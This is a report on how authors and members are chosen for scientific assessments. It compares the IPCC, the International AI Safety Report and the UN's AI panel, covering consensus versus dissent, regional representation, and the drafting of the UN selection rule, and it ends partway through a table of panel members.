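Conflicts between governments and authors arise in the volumes on the effects of climate change and on cutting emissions, where facts and values are harder to separate. Governments sometimes object that a description of climate risk is too subjective and threatens their interests. De Pryck and Hulme suggest that a government that objects may be protecting its economy, or may sincerely disagree about where science ends and politics begins.

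A vague sentence in an approved summary could therefore be a compromise among authors, among delegates, or between the two groups. Comparing the authors' final draft with the approved text would show what changed during approval. The chapters are better for studying the effect of the authors' origins, because governments accept them without negotiating each line. In the summary, a dispute between Saudi and German delegates could be mistaken for a disagreement between Saudi and German scientists.

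Neither AI assessment has government approval, so the IPCC's struggles over its summaries are a poor guide to how well the assessments' authors will agree. The IPCC's experience with chapter teams is more relevant.

### Consensus and recorded dissent

Authors who cannot agree may look for wording everyone accepts or publish the disagreement. Suppose ten of twelve authors expect the sea to rise by 0.3 to 0.6 metres this century, and the other two think it could rise by 2 metres. The team could print only the majority's range, which would hide the risk that worries the minority. It could print a range of 0.3 to 2 metres, but readers wouldn't know that most authors consider the upper end unlikely. Or it could print the majority's range, followed by the minority's figure and reasons.

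Averaging also hides disagreement. The authors who estimated 40, 58 and 64 would report 54, as would three authors who all estimated 54. A government planning for the worst would want to know how much the individual estimates differed.

The main argument for a single text is that it carries more authority. Supporters of consensus hold that trained people who examine the same evidence should reach the same conclusion, so open disagreement suggests that they haven't finished the work or have let their values influence their conclusions. Governments also find one answer easier to use than several. But a report that bases its authority on unanimity is easy to attack, because critics need to find only one qualified dissenter. The IPCC did not claim unanimity even in 1990, when the foreword to its first scientific volume mentioned "a minority of opinions which we have not been able to accommodate".

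Opponents of compulsory consensus argue that it pushes experts into agreeing too early. Some would have authors vote, or would use expert elicitation, which collects each expert's judgement separately and shows how far the judgements differ. Others think publishing a minority view makes a report more credible, because readers can see that the process was fair. They compare assessments to courts, whose rulings carry authority even when the judges are divided. The comparison is imperfect, because a court has to decide the case before it, while scientists can say they don't yet know.

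Recording dissent also has drawbacks. A lobby group can quote two dissenters as if they spoke for half the field, and an author may dissent to please an employer or a government. Asking dissenters to give their evidence would reduce both problems but not remove them.

Dissent may matter most to an author who is the only one from their region. A consensus text can leave out that person's objection even though the author list suggests that the region agreed. A formal right to object may not be enough. The IPCC's procedures allow minority reports on its summaries, but participants rarely use them. There has been some open disagreement in AI assessments, including an Irish dissent from the International AI Safety Report, and some reformers want dissenting footnotes to become routine.

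## How were the authors of the International AI Safety Report chosen?

The British government chose Yoshua Bengio to chair the International AI Safety Report, and he chose the writers. Other governments have a say only through the advisory panel. When contributors cannot agree, Bengio decides on the text.

### Who controls the text

The rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a short statement of principles and procedures. It applied to the interim report and the first full edition, and called for a review before any later ones. It gives the chair the final decision on the report's scope, the writing group's membership, and the content, including the final wording.

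The writers draft the text. Bengio appoints them "from a range of backgrounds and areas of expertise". The procedures don't require a public call for candidates or a minimum number of writers from any region. Bengio also appoints the senior advisers, who give the writers direction and support. The procedures don't let either group have a dissent printed.

Governments choose the Expert Advisory Panel. Each country at the Bletchley summit could nominate one member, as could the EU and the UN, and the OECD (an organisation of mostly rich countries) had joined them by January 2025. Bengio chairs the panel, which meets at least twice for each report and gives feedback on drafts. The panel may also have influence at the start of the process. In his foreword to *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)*, Bengio (2024) thanked the members for "initially shaping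 the report's scope".

Suppose a panel member thinks a draft understates how badly AI models perform in Portuguese. She can raise this at a meeting, and the secretariat will collect her comment with the others and coordinate any edits. If another member disagrees, Bengio and the secretariat look for wording that both can accept. If they fail, Bengio decides. When the near-final version arrives, she can ask for her view to appear in a footnote or an appendix, but she can't remove a sentence or delay publication.

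The secretariat has no vote, but it advises Bengio on whom to recruit and on making the report suitable for policymakers. For the January 2025 edition, eight of its ten members worked at the British government's AI Safety Institute and two at Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded. The British government was therefore the only government on the panel with staff close to the drafting.

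*International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) describes the final say a little differently, stating that the experts writing it "collectively had full discretion over its content". Both descriptions could be accurate if Bengio seldom overrules his writers, but the procedures allow him to.

The procedures also call for openness about contributors' interests. The January 2025 contributor list gives affiliations and notes that Pascale Fung, a senior adviser, contributed before joining Meta. Unlike IARC's lists of participants, it includes no declarations of shareholdings, consulting or research funding.

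### Who wrote and who advised

Ninety-six people worked on the January 2025 edition: the chair, 30 writers (including a scientific lead and a lead writer), 33 panel members and 32 senior advisers. Public accounts have blurred these roles. Mila's *Launch of the First International Report on AI Safety* (2025) described a team of 96 experts "nominated by 30 countries, the UN, EU, and OECD", but those bodies nominated only the 33 panel members.

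The International AI Safety Report prints affiliations beside names, so readers can check whether writers were chosen for expertise and advisory panel members for representation. The first table lists each writer under the country where their institution is based, with Hong Kong counted as part of China, and each panel member under the country that nominated them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February 2026, had 33 writers. The tables use a sample of eighteen for this edition, all of whom worked on one or both of the updates published while it was being prepared. Bengio, Clare and colleagues published the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in October 2025, and Bengio and colleagues published the second in November.

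| Where they worked, or who nominated them | Writers, January 2025 | Sample of writers, late 2025 | Panel, January 2025 | Panel, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 16 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| United Kingdom | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Canada | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rest of Europe | 4 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
| Asia and the Middle East | 2 | 0 | 11 | 11 |
| Africa | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Latin America | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
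| Australia and New Zealand | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| EU, OECD and UN | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 30 | 18 | 33 | 32 |

In January 2025, 27 of the 30 writers worked in Europe or North America, and more than half worked in the United States. The only two based elsewhere were Leila Khalatbari, at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, and Kwan Yee Ng, at Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation.

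Only 7 per cent of the writers worked in the Global South, as Carbon Brief defines it, compared with 10 per cent at the IPCC in 1990. But the team was so small that one more writer working there would have added three percentage points, and researchers on advanced AI are more geographically concentrated than climate scientists. By the same definition, 16 of the 30 countries on the panel are in the Global South. The writers might also look more varied if counted by citizenship, as the IPCC's do, but the lists don't give citizenship.

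The second table sorts the same people by employer, except that its last column shows the panel in July 2025, when the 2026 edition was in preparation. That column comes from the UK government's list of panel members, titled *International AI Safety Report*. The list gives South Korea's member the same job as Nigeria's, apparently by mistake, so the table counts him under Seoul National University, his affiliation in January.

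| Employer | Writers, January 2025 | Sample of writers, late 2025 | Panel, January 2025 | Panel, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities and research institutes | 20 | 11 | 8 | 7 |
| Think tanks, non-profits and similar groups | 9 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| National governments and public bodies | 0 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Companies | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 |
| EU, OECD and UN | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Independent | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
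| Vacant | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

A few of these labels are debatable. For instance, the table lists the Dutch government's scientific council as a public body, though its members do research. Relabelling such cases would not change the main result that most of the panel worked for a government and none of the writers did.

The panel also behaves more like a group of delegates. Between January and July 2025, the American, Kenyan, Emirati and OECD members changed, and the Australian and Philippine seats became vacant. The new American member, Abby Warren, was a deputy general counsel at the Department of Commerce. According to the British list, members' tasks also include promoting the report's findings in their own countries. The Australian government's *International AI safety report 2026* (2025) calls Liming Zhu, who later filled the Australian seat, its "representative" on the panel.

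Expertise and representation overlap more than the tables show, however. The governments of Brazil, Chile, China, India and South Korea all nominated researchers from universities or national academies. The senior advisers, whom Bengio chose, were also more geographically spread than the writers, with five of the 32 working at universities in Brazil, Chile, China or South Korea.

Writers didn't need to be senior to count as experts. The University of Cambridge reported that Tiancheng Hu, one of its PhD students, co-wrote the section on current capabilities for the 2026 edition. In a field that moves quickly, a doctoral student may know the latest tests better than a famous professor. But the procedures don't require anyone to publish the reasons for choosing a writer, so outsiders can't tell how Bengio compared the candidates. The lists show that he recruited from places with many AI researchers,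 but they don't show whether he found the best people for each section.

By 2026, the report listed many people as authors who had not drafted it. That edition (Bengio, 2026) names 91 co-authors besides Bengio, including panel members such as India's Balaraman Ravindran and China's Yi Zeng. The full list of 92 is far more international than the team that drafted the report.

### The Irish dissent

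The interim report of May 2024 ends with a page headed "Differing views". Of the panel's 32 members at the time, only Ciarán Seoighe, from Ireland, has entries there, and he has two.

The first concerns the report's tone, which Seoighe found "excessively negative". He accepted that the report described the future of AI as open, but he thought its language could leave readers believing that the outlook was bleak whatever anyone did. Policymakers, he thought, might then take less notice of the report.

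In his second entry, he asked for later editions to assess how generative AI affects education, democracy and the supply of information, and to cover regulation as well as technical fixes. He also wanted them to explain how human rights assessments can reduce risks before anyone builds or deploys a system, and called the lack of this "a significant omission".

Seoighe, who was deputy head of Ireland's research funding agency, didn't present the objections as his alone. In Silicon Republic's *‘The stakes are high’* (2025), he described himself as a conduit between the report and Irish specialists, who had been especially vocal about human rights. He said the team in Britain had dealt with those objections in later drafts. He also explained that the report was meant to address the question "what can go wrong?", which suggests he had come to accept much of its emphasis on risk.

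One of the specialists he named was Susan Leavy, a researcher on AI ethics at University College Dublin. She is not listed as a contributor to the interim report, but the January 2025 edition lists her as a senior adviser. Seoighe said that she had joined the core writing group, which doesn't match that listing. A panel member without a vote could therefore help to change both the report's text and who worked on it.

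It is harder to tell why the other 31 members recorded no dissent. They may have agreed with the text or got the changes they wanted during drafting. Some may have thought a formal objection too confrontational, or had too little time to read the draft closely. Contributors still disagreed on "several questions, minor and major", according to the report, so the page of differing views can't be a full record.

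### Was the process too narrow?

Pouget and colleagues made the main criticisms a few months after the interim report. They objected that only a few dozen countries had taken part, most of them high-income, and that the British government had "unilaterally established the procedures", including the chair's control of the text. They also objected that the report covered only risks, when many countries care at least as much about the benefits of AI. One of the co-authors, Ng, was already a writer on the report, and another, Claire Dennis, is listed in its secretariat for January 2025.

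The criticism about income is accurate as to the number of countries. By the World Bank's classification, 19 of the panel's original 30 countries are high-income, and only Rwanda is low-income. But well over half of the world's people live in the 30 countries, which include China, India, Indonesia, Nigeria and Brazil. Pakistan and Egypt have no representative on the panel because Britain did not invite them to a summit in 2023. The procedures called for a review of the panel after each later summit, but the same 30 countries were still on it in July 2025, after summits in Seoul and Paris.

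It is less clear who set the procedures. The UK government (2025) states that the chair and the panel agreed them. Both accounts could be true, since the UK government may have written the procedures and the panel accepted them. But it published them in the same month that it announced the panel, so the panel's members probably had little opportunity to change much. According to the UK government, Bengio said at the announcement that countries which had signed the Bletchley declaration would "all have a hand in its writing". The panel had a smaller role in the updates of late 2025, for which it "provided technical feedback only".

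The writers came from several fields, but a count shows that few of them worked outside Europe and North America. Pouget and colleagues did not raise this problem, and thought the group was diverse in both region and field. Adding more countries to the panel would not change the regional imbalance, because the panel doesn't choose the writers.

### Speed, depth and independence

The best argument for this arrangement is its speed. Bengio's team published the interim report about six months after the summit that commissioned it, and the first full edition eight months later. According to Pouget and colleagues, an IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years.

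The writers finished the report on 5 December 2024. OpenAI then released early results for a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models on difficult tests of programming and abstract reasoning. Bengio added a note about o3 to the front of the report, telling readers to bear in mind that AI had advanced since the team assessed the risks. The report came out in late January 2025, and the note also mentions a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released that month. The note would probably have missed the deadline if thirty governments had needed to approve it line by line.

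A second argument is about technical depth. Pouget and colleagues think vetting the evidence on frontier AI may require a sizable group of highly competent scientists who can act independently. A panel with more than half its members working for governments or international bodies would struggle to do this, even if those members are good at their own jobs.

The third is independence. Under the procedures, governments cannot veto the text. Bengio kept private-sector representatives out of the interim report to avoid conflicts of interest, and afterwards invited companies and civil society groups to submit evidence. The January 2025 edition lists 14 companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and 19 civil society organisations as reviewers. None of its writers gave a company as an affiliation. IARC treats industry scientists similarly.

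All three arguments support giving a small group of scientists control of the text, but they do much less to explain why so few of those scientists worked outside Europe and North America. Bengio could have appointed a researcher in Bangalore or Nairobi as quickly as one in Boston.

A shortage of time may explain the limited regional variety among the interim report's 17 writers. For the January 2025 edition, Bengio had eight more months, kept all 17 and added 13. Twelve of the newcomers worked in Europe or the United States, and the other was independent. Eleven of the 18 writers sampled from the 2025 updates were also new. Ten of them worked in Europe or North America, and the eleventh was independent. The full team of 33 may be more varied than this sample, but after two more rounds of recruitment, a shortage of time is no longer a convincing explanation.

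A shortage of candidates might justify drawing the writing team from only a few places. Many of the people who test frontier models for dangerous abilities work in San Francisco or London, and a professor of machine learning elsewhere may never have run such a test. That is a good reason for a narrow team on cyberattacks or biological weapons, but a weaker one for the January 2025 edition's sections on jobs, bias and the global divide in AI research. Knowledge of other regions would have helped there, and governments' own nominees show that there are academics to ask.

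### The 2026 edition

The second full edition kept the same structure, with Bengio as chair and no change in who had final control of the text. It has three more writers than the first and eight fewer senior advisers, 24 instead of 32. It focuses more narrowly on "emerging risks", which probably strengthens the case for technical specialists but may make the report less useful to governments mainly worried about access to AI.

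The International AI Safety Report added two updates because AI develops so quickly that a yearly report can be out of date within months. Smaller groups of writers covered new capabilities in the October 2025 update, and safeguards and risk management in the November one.

The largest political change was the absence of the United States. It had a seat on the panel for the first edition, and both updates still listed thirty countries, but the 2026 edition lists 29 and does not include it. Bengio said that the American government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The procedures contain no step at which governments sign the report, so this seems to mean that it refused to be listed as a backer. The Department of Commerce, which had supplied the American panel members, did not respond when asked about the decision, so it is unclear whether the administration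 disliked the content or was avoiding international commitments generally, as it was in climate and health.

The refusal had little effect on the writing. Five of the eighteen writers sampled from the updates worked at American universities, and they didn't need a government to nominate them. At the IPCC, American academics had to find another nominator when their government withdrew. A government that objected this strongly at an IPCC approval session could have held up the summary. Here, the US government could only remove its name, which protected the text but left the report without the backing of the country where most leading AI companies are based.

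The report has no permanent host. When the first edition came out, the British government said it had agreed with the participating countries to keep providing the secretariat until they settled on a suitable international host, and that Bengio would stay on as chair for 2025. He also chaired the 2026 edition and now co-chairs the UN AI panel. Pouget and colleagues, who want an expert-led report to continue alongside a UN one, suggested the OECD, the International Science Council or the network of national AI safety institutes as hosts. The present procedures set out the chair's powers in detail but not how to choose the next chair or remove one, so a new host will need to add rules for both.

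## How did governments agree on a selection rule for the UN's AI panel?

In September 2024, UN member states agreed in the Global Digital Compact to create an AI panel, but they did not decide how to choose its members. They later negotiated the selection rule for about eight months, whereas the British government published its rules for choosing the International AI Safety Report's writers in a few pages. Costa Rica and Spain led the UN talks as co-facilitators, and their ambassadors consulted the other governments and issued the drafts.

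Governments disagreed mainly about who would apply the selection criteria, and little about the criteria themselves. The United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025), which the co-facilitators issued on 28 February, proposed independent experts chosen for scientific merit and impartiality, with a balance of regions, genders, cultures and languages.

### Who wanted what

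The Group of 77 (G77), a bloc of 134 developing countries that often negotiates jointly with China, wanted a body modelled on the IPCC. The G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025), delivered on 19 February, described three levels: a plenary of government representatives, a bureau elected by member states "based on equitable geographical representation", and independent scientists, chosen through a nomination and review process similar to the IPCC's, who would do the work.

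The elements paper proposed a selection committee instead. In its statement of 14 March, the G77 "strongly rejects" that committee as unnecessary, because states would elect the bureau and the scientists would be chosen against set criteria. The group still wanted scientists to be chosen for their expertise, through "merit-based" selection, but it wanted governments to have authority over the body they worked for. It also asked for fellowships and training, which would give later selectors more candidates from the Global South.

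Tony Oweke, who negotiated for the G77 group of developing countries, writes for the Council on Foreign Relations that his side wanted more say in nominating experts and a limited channel for guidance from governments. He recalls that the Global North "fervently opposed any channel for potential government influence". This is one side's account, though the G77's statements support what he says about its demands. Iran took a harder line than those statements, saying that the choice of experts "must remain firmly under the authority of Member States" (Rahimi-Midani, 2025, *UN Launches AI Panel and Dialogue, But Questions Linger*).

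The two sides agreed more easily on limiting the influence of technology companies. According to Oweke, governments also wanted to limit the influence of UN agencies, which compete with one another for mandates and money.

Companies and civil society groups had far less time than governments to make their case. The timeline in the United Nations' *AI Panel and Dialogue* lists twelve meetings for governments between January and June 2025, and two for everyone else. Outsiders could also write in. After the second of their meetings, a group of organisations did so in Article 19's *Joint Letter on the AI Panel and Global Dialogue Modalities Resolution* (2025).

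### The drafts compared

The table shows how the selection clause changed from the zero draft (the first full text) to the resolution. "States' nominations" means names that governments put forward.

| Text (2025) | Who chooses | Rule on geography or employer | States' nominations | Effect on forty seats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero draft, 19 March | The Secretary-General appoints 20 experts; the General Assembly elects 40 advisers | "Geographical and gender balance"; advisers' seats shared equally among the regional groups | Invited for the expert seats, along with names from stakeholders and expert networks | Eight advisers from each group |
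| Revision 1, 15 May | An appointment committee of 20, half elected from states' nominees and half appointed by the Secretary-General | Chairs and vice-chairs drawn from the regional groups | States nominate half the selectors | No fixed share reported |
| Revision 2, 4 June | The Secretary-General recommends a "closed list"; the Assembly appoints | "Geographic and gender balance" | "Due consideration", along with other nominations | No numerical limit on any country |
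| Revision 3, 24 June | The Secretary-General recommends a list; the Assembly appoints | Adds "balanced geographic representation" and a limit of two per nationality | As in Revision 2 | At least 20 nationalities; no country above 5% |
| Revision 4, 17 July | As in Revision 3 | Keeps "balanced geographic representation"; the limit is now two per affiliation | Not mentioned | At least 20 institutions; no numerical limit on any country |
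| Resolution, 26 August | As in Revision 3 | Keeps "balanced geographic representation"; two per nationality and two per affiliation | "Due consideration", with no mention of other nominations | At least 20 nationalities and 20 institutions; no country above 5% |

### Two committees

The zero draft largely separated expertise from representation by proposing a committee for each. The Secretary-General would appoint twenty people to an Expert Committee after considering their expertise, their range of disciplines, and geographical and gender balance. They would serve for three years, renewable once. The General Assembly would elect an Advisory Committee and "distribute the forty seats equally among the regional groups". Members of both committees would serve in a personal capacity. The International Chamber of Commerce reproduced the relevant paragraphs in its response to the draft.

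Equal shares would have given each of the five regional groups eight of the forty advisers. Africa, Asia-Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean would together have had 24, or 60 per cent. Countries would not have been equally represented, because the groups differ in size. The African group, with 54 states, would have had about one seat for every seven states, and the Eastern European group, with 23, about one for every three. Seats would not have matched population either, because the Asia-Pacific group contains more than half of the world's people and would have had a fifth of the seats.

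The advisers would also have had less power than the experts. According to *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), from CADE, a project that supports civil society organisations in digital policy, the Expert Committee would oversee everything the panel published, choose the research areas and assign members of both committees to working groups. The Advisory Committee would "contribute". No region had a guaranteed number of expert seats, so the Secretary-General could have chosen all twenty experts from one regional group, giving it 28 of the sixty places and complete control of the output. The requirement to consider geographical balance makes that very unlikely, but the equal regional shares of adviser seats would not have prevented it.

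The zero draft would still have given its advisers more to do than the International AI Safety Report gives its advisory panel, because it would have let them join the working groups that prepared assessments.

The chamber welcomed the small Expert Committee because it could keep up with the technology. It also wanted company scientists to be eligible, arguing that much AI expertise is in the private sector, and asked how advisers would be elected. *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* (Morse, Trager and Lall, 2025) uses the zero draft as the starting point for its own design.

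### An appointment committee, then a list

After five rounds of talks on the zero draft, the co-facilitators replaced the two committees with a single panel of forty. Under Revision 1, as described in CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), an Independent Appointment Committee of twenty would have chosen the panel's members. Member states would have nominated candidates for ten of the committee's places and elected them through a new "Plenary on AI", a subsidiary of the General Assembly. The Secretary-General would have appointed the other ten.

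Under this plan, governments would have elected half of the selection committee but would not have directly chosen any of the panel's members. If the committee had decided by simple majority, neither the ten people elected by states nor the Secretary-General's ten appointees could have approved a candidate without at least one vote from the other group. The G77 would have gained a plenary, though one with less power than the IPCC's, but would have had to accept a kind of selection committee, which it had rejected in March.

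According to CADE's *Second revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025), Revision 1 also called for the panel to have two co-chairs and three vice-chairs from the five regional groups. This presumably meant one officer from each group.

Revision 2 of the UN General Assembly's text, dated 4 June, appeared less than three weeks later and dropped the appointment committee and the plenary. The Secretary-General would issue an open call, assess the candidates against criteria and recommend a "closed list of forty members" for the Assembly to appoint. The revision also dropped the regional rule for vice-chairs but kept one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. This co-chair rule was in the zero draft and is also in the final resolution, where it is the only guarantee of a place for developing countries.

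Civil society groups objected. Global Partners Digital, which works on human rights and digital policy, published *Final Stretch, High Stakes* on 17 June 2025. The organisation called Revision 2 "a clear regression" and its appointment process "more state-centric". It wanted outside groups to have a broader role in selection and warned against "a purely state-led selection process".

That warning only partly applies to Revision 2. Governments would still approve the final list, but they had lost the power to elect half the selectors. Anyone could answer the open call, and the Secretary-General would choose the forty names. A better objection is that the draft removed independent scrutiny, because it put no separate body between the Secretary-General's office and the Assembly and did not require anyone to explain the choices. An appointment committee would not necessarily have done better,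 because states electing ten of its members might have started bargaining over seats before anyone had read an application.

Global Partners Digital reported that the G77 and China did not support Revision 2 either, and that they wanted more help for developing countries with their own AI policies and a leading role for member states in AI governance. Other critics thought the draft already depended too much on governments.

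### Nationality and affiliation

The UN General Assembly's Revision 3, of 24 June, was the first to limit how many members could come from one country, allowing "no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality". It also barred UN employees, put "balanced geographic representation" into the sentence establishing the panel, and dropped the word "closed" from the description of the list.

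The limit of two members per nationality means that the forty seats must go to at least twenty nationalities, and that no country can hold more than 5 per cent of them. Each regional group has more than twenty member states, so the limit alone would allow a single group to fill the whole panel. To spread the seats across regions, the panel depends on "balanced geographic representation", for which no number is set.

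The limit could exclude a lot of expertise. More than half of the writers of the January 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report worked in the United States. At the same rate, about 21 of 40 panel members would work there, and the limit would exclude 19 of them if all were American citizens. The actual number would be lower, because many researchers in the United States hold other passports. Rahimi-Midani thinks the rule "may exclude world-class talent" while leaving powerful states room to influence appointments quietly.

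Each state has the same limit, just as each has one vote in the General Assembly, so the rule does not favour population over expertise either. India has more than a sixth of the world's people but can have no more seats than Iceland.

Revision 4, of 17 July, changed the limit to two members "of the same affiliation" and set no limit for nationality. A country with twenty strong institutions could in principle have filled all forty seats, with two members from each. The draft also removed the promise to consider member states' nominations and added that the Secretary-General should take account of candidates from countries at "varying levels of technological development, including from developing countries".

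The drafts don't record who asked for these changes. A limit on affiliation fits the widely shared wish to keep companies at a distance, and removing the reference to states' nominations fits what richer countries wanted. Both changes would have weakened protections that mattered to the G77, which may be why the changes did not last.

Negotiations continued into August. *AI Governance Cooperation* (2025), a blog post that reproduces the UN's list of documents, shows a fifth revision dated 1 August. The President of the General Assembly submitted the final draft, which the Assembly catalogued under the date 18 August. That draft included the limits on both nationality and affiliation.

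Together, the two limits would still let the Secretary-General choose forty people who all work in California, if there were two from each of twenty nationalities and two from each of twenty universities and companies. Whether that panel had "balanced geographic representation" would depend on whether one counted nationalities or workplaces, and the resolution doesn't specify which. For the IPCC's seventh assessment, that choice changes the Global South's share by about eight percentage points.

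Dual citizens raise a smaller problem. The UN General Assembly's *Statute of the International Law Commission* allows only one member of each nationality among the commission's 34 legal experts, and counts a dual national under the state where he "ordinarily exercises civil and political rights". Under that test, Yamina Saheb, the French and Algerian IPCC author who lives in Paris, would probably count as French. The resolution on the AI panel has no such test, so a dual citizen could use up a place under both countries' limits, or the selectors could count her towards whichever country still has room.

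### The agreed text

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. No state insisted on a vote, but this does not mean that all of them were enthusiastic about the resolution. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members six months later, the United States demanded a recorded vote and opposed the panel.

Two paragraphs of the UN General Assembly's resolution set the membership rule. In one, the Assembly creates a panel of forty people "with balanced geographic representation", who serve for three years in a personal capacity. In the other, it asks the Secretary-General to publish criteria with an open call and recommend forty people. He must choose them for their "outstanding expertise" in AI and related fields, with a mix of disciplines and a balance of regions and genders. He must also take account of candidates from countries at different levels of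 technological development and give "due consideration to nominations from Member States". The resolution also sets limits on nationality and affiliation and bars UN employees.

The commitment to consider nominations favours governments slightly more than it did in June. Revisions 2 and 3 asked the Secretary-General to consider "nominations submitted by Member States and other nominations", but the resolution mentions only those from member states. A university or campaign group can still encourage someone to answer the open call, but it has no assurance that this person will get the same attention as a government's nominee.

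"Due consideration" doesn't guarantee anyone a seat, whereas IPBES reserves at least 80 per cent of its places for people from governments' lists. Under the resolution, the Secretary-General could consider every government's nominee carefully and choose none of them, or choose all forty members from governments' lists. Governments that wanted more influence and those that wanted less could therefore both cite the wording in their favour.

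The G77 accepted the compromise but made clear that it had wanted more. In its statement at the adoption, it said it had shown "considerable flexibility" and recalled its demand for "meaningful participation in nomination processes". It named provisions on capacity-building as its first priority, ahead of nominations. Those provisions had grown from Revision 3 onwards, which may be partly why the group compromised on selection.

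Governments also had difficulty agreeing on what to negotiate next. According to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* (2025), the most significant change after Revision 4 was to the clause on this subject. Revision 3 included a plan for a separate General Assembly resolution on AI governance, which proved contentious. Revision 4 reduced this to a declaration, and the final text reduced it further to consultations on "common understandings". There is no public record of a government conceding a point on membership in return for one on this clause, though it could have happened.

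### Questions left open

The resolution lists criteria without ranking them, so it gives no rule for choosing between a leading specialist from an already well-represented region and a good but less eminent one from a region with few members. The Secretary-General has to publish the criteria, but not scores or reasons.

Revision 2 only "encourages" disclosure of conflicts of interest, but Revision 3, written later in the talks, requires it. The resolution does not say that any conflict excludes a person from the panel, and it does not name anyone to judge the disclosures. At IPBES, a committee judges them.

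The final text also does not say whether members can serve a second term. The zero draft would have let members of both committees serve twice, and would have staggered appointments by shortening the first experts' terms to two years. The final text does not stagger appointments. All forty members' terms end on 11 February 2029, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026). No rule sets the mix of experienced members and newcomers, so the next Secretary-General to make recommendations could replace everyone at once or try to keep most of them.

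The resolution's largest omission is rules of procedure for the panel. The plenaries of the IPCC and IPBES decide how those bodies prepare reports and reach decisions. The UN AI panel has no plenary, and the resolution doesn't specify who should write the panel's rules. Oweke says governments could not agree on detailed principles and adopted a vague text "out of political expediency". When the Assembly appointed the panel, Britain's representative asked its members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they agreed.

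The members had to work much of this out while writing. At a General Assembly briefing in June 2026, Yoshua Bengio said they had formed seven working groups and let each person rank the groups and choose where to contribute (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026, automatic transcript). Each group had a volunteer facilitator, who kept it on schedule but had no extra say. A smaller group, with at least one volunteer from each working group, met weekly to make urgent editorial decisions, and any member could attend.

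The resolution does not address how this arrangement affects regional balance. Forty people divided among seven groups is about six per group, and no rule requires those six to come from different regions. The editorial group relied on volunteers, though most members already had two or three meetings a week. At the IPCC, authors with the fewest resources tended to drop out as the work went on. The same pressures could leave the UN panel's editing to members whose employers give them the most time, even though the full panel is balanced.

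Governments will have a chance to revise the rule before they need a second panel. The General Assembly plans to review the Global Digital Compact during its eighty-second session, which begins in September 2027. Under earlier drafts, the Assembly would also have reviewed the panel then. The G77 opposed this in March 2025, and the final text provides only that the Assembly "may" consider whether to continue the panel's terms of reference.

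## Who was appointed to the UN's AI panel, and was the choice accepted?

Applications opened on 25 September 2025, a month after the General Assembly adopted the resolution setting out its selection rule, and closed on 31 October. Under the United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates*, anyone could apply by filling in a form and emailing a CV of up to three pages. Applications had to be in English, and the post was unpaid. The call repeated the resolution's criteria and listed dozens of relevant fields, including robotics, agriculture and international law. One of the fields was safety and alignment, the study of how to stop AI systems from causing harm or pursuing the wrong goals.

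The panel's forty places drew at least 2,600 applications, about 65 for each place. The International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed them, according to the United Nations' *Newly Appointed Panel on Artificial Intelligence Will Provide Rigorous, Independent, Scientific Insight*. Guterres called their review independent. All three bodies also supply staff for the panel's secretariat, so they now work with the people they helped to choose.

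According to the United Nations, reviewers assessed every candidate's expertise, and the forty members were then chosen on both expertise and the resolution's other criteria. *AI ‘moving at the speed of light’ warns Guterres* (Global Issues, 2026) reports that Amandeep Gill, Guterres's technology envoy, similarly told journalists that the experts were chosen for globally recognised expertise, and that geography and gender "also came into play".

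This sounds like a minimum standard of expertise followed by balancing, but the UN's accounts include no scores, weights, shortlist or reasons for individual choices. If 600 people met the standard, the selectors could have filled every region without accepting a weaker candidate, but if only 60 did, they would have had little room for balance. The accounts also don't break down the applications by region, so outsiders can't compare applicants' chances as they can for the IPCC's Working Group III.

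### The forty members

The table is based on the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members*, which gives each member's country and a short biography. The regional groups are those the UN uses for elections. "West" means the Western European and Others Group, which for elections includes Australia, Canada, Israel, Türkiye and the United States. Each member's sector and field are judgements based on the biography, and some members could fit under more than one.

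| Group | Member | Nationality | Works in | Sector | Main field |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | Girmaw Abebe Tadesse | Ethiopia | Kenya | Company (Microsoft) | Applied AI |
| Africa | Tegawendé Bissyandé | Burkina Faso | Luxembourg | University | AI and computing |
| Africa | Adji Bousso Dieng | Senegal | United States | University | Applied AI |
| Africa | Awa Bousso Dramé | Cabo Verde | Not stated | Company (CoastGIS) | Applied AI |
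| Africa | Mennatallah El-Assady | Egypt | Switzerland | University | Human–AI interaction |
| Africa | Vukosi Marivate | South Africa | South Africa | University | Applied AI |
| Africa | Joyce Nakatumba Nabende | Uganda | Uganda | University | AI and computing |
| Africa | Rita Orji | Nigeria | Canada | University | Human–AI interaction |
| Asia-Pacific | Tuka Alhanai | United Arab Emirates | United Arab Emirates | University | AI and computing |
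| Asia-Pacific | Hoda Heidari | Iran | United States | University | Society and governance |
| Asia-Pacific | Juho Kim | South Korea | South Korea | University | Human–AI interaction |
| Asia-Pacific | Bilal Mateen | Pakistan | Not stated | Non-profit (PATH) | Applied AI |
| Asia-Pacific | Yutaka Matsuo | Japan | Japan | University | AI and computing |
| Asia-Pacific | Balaraman Ravindran | India | India | University | AI and computing |
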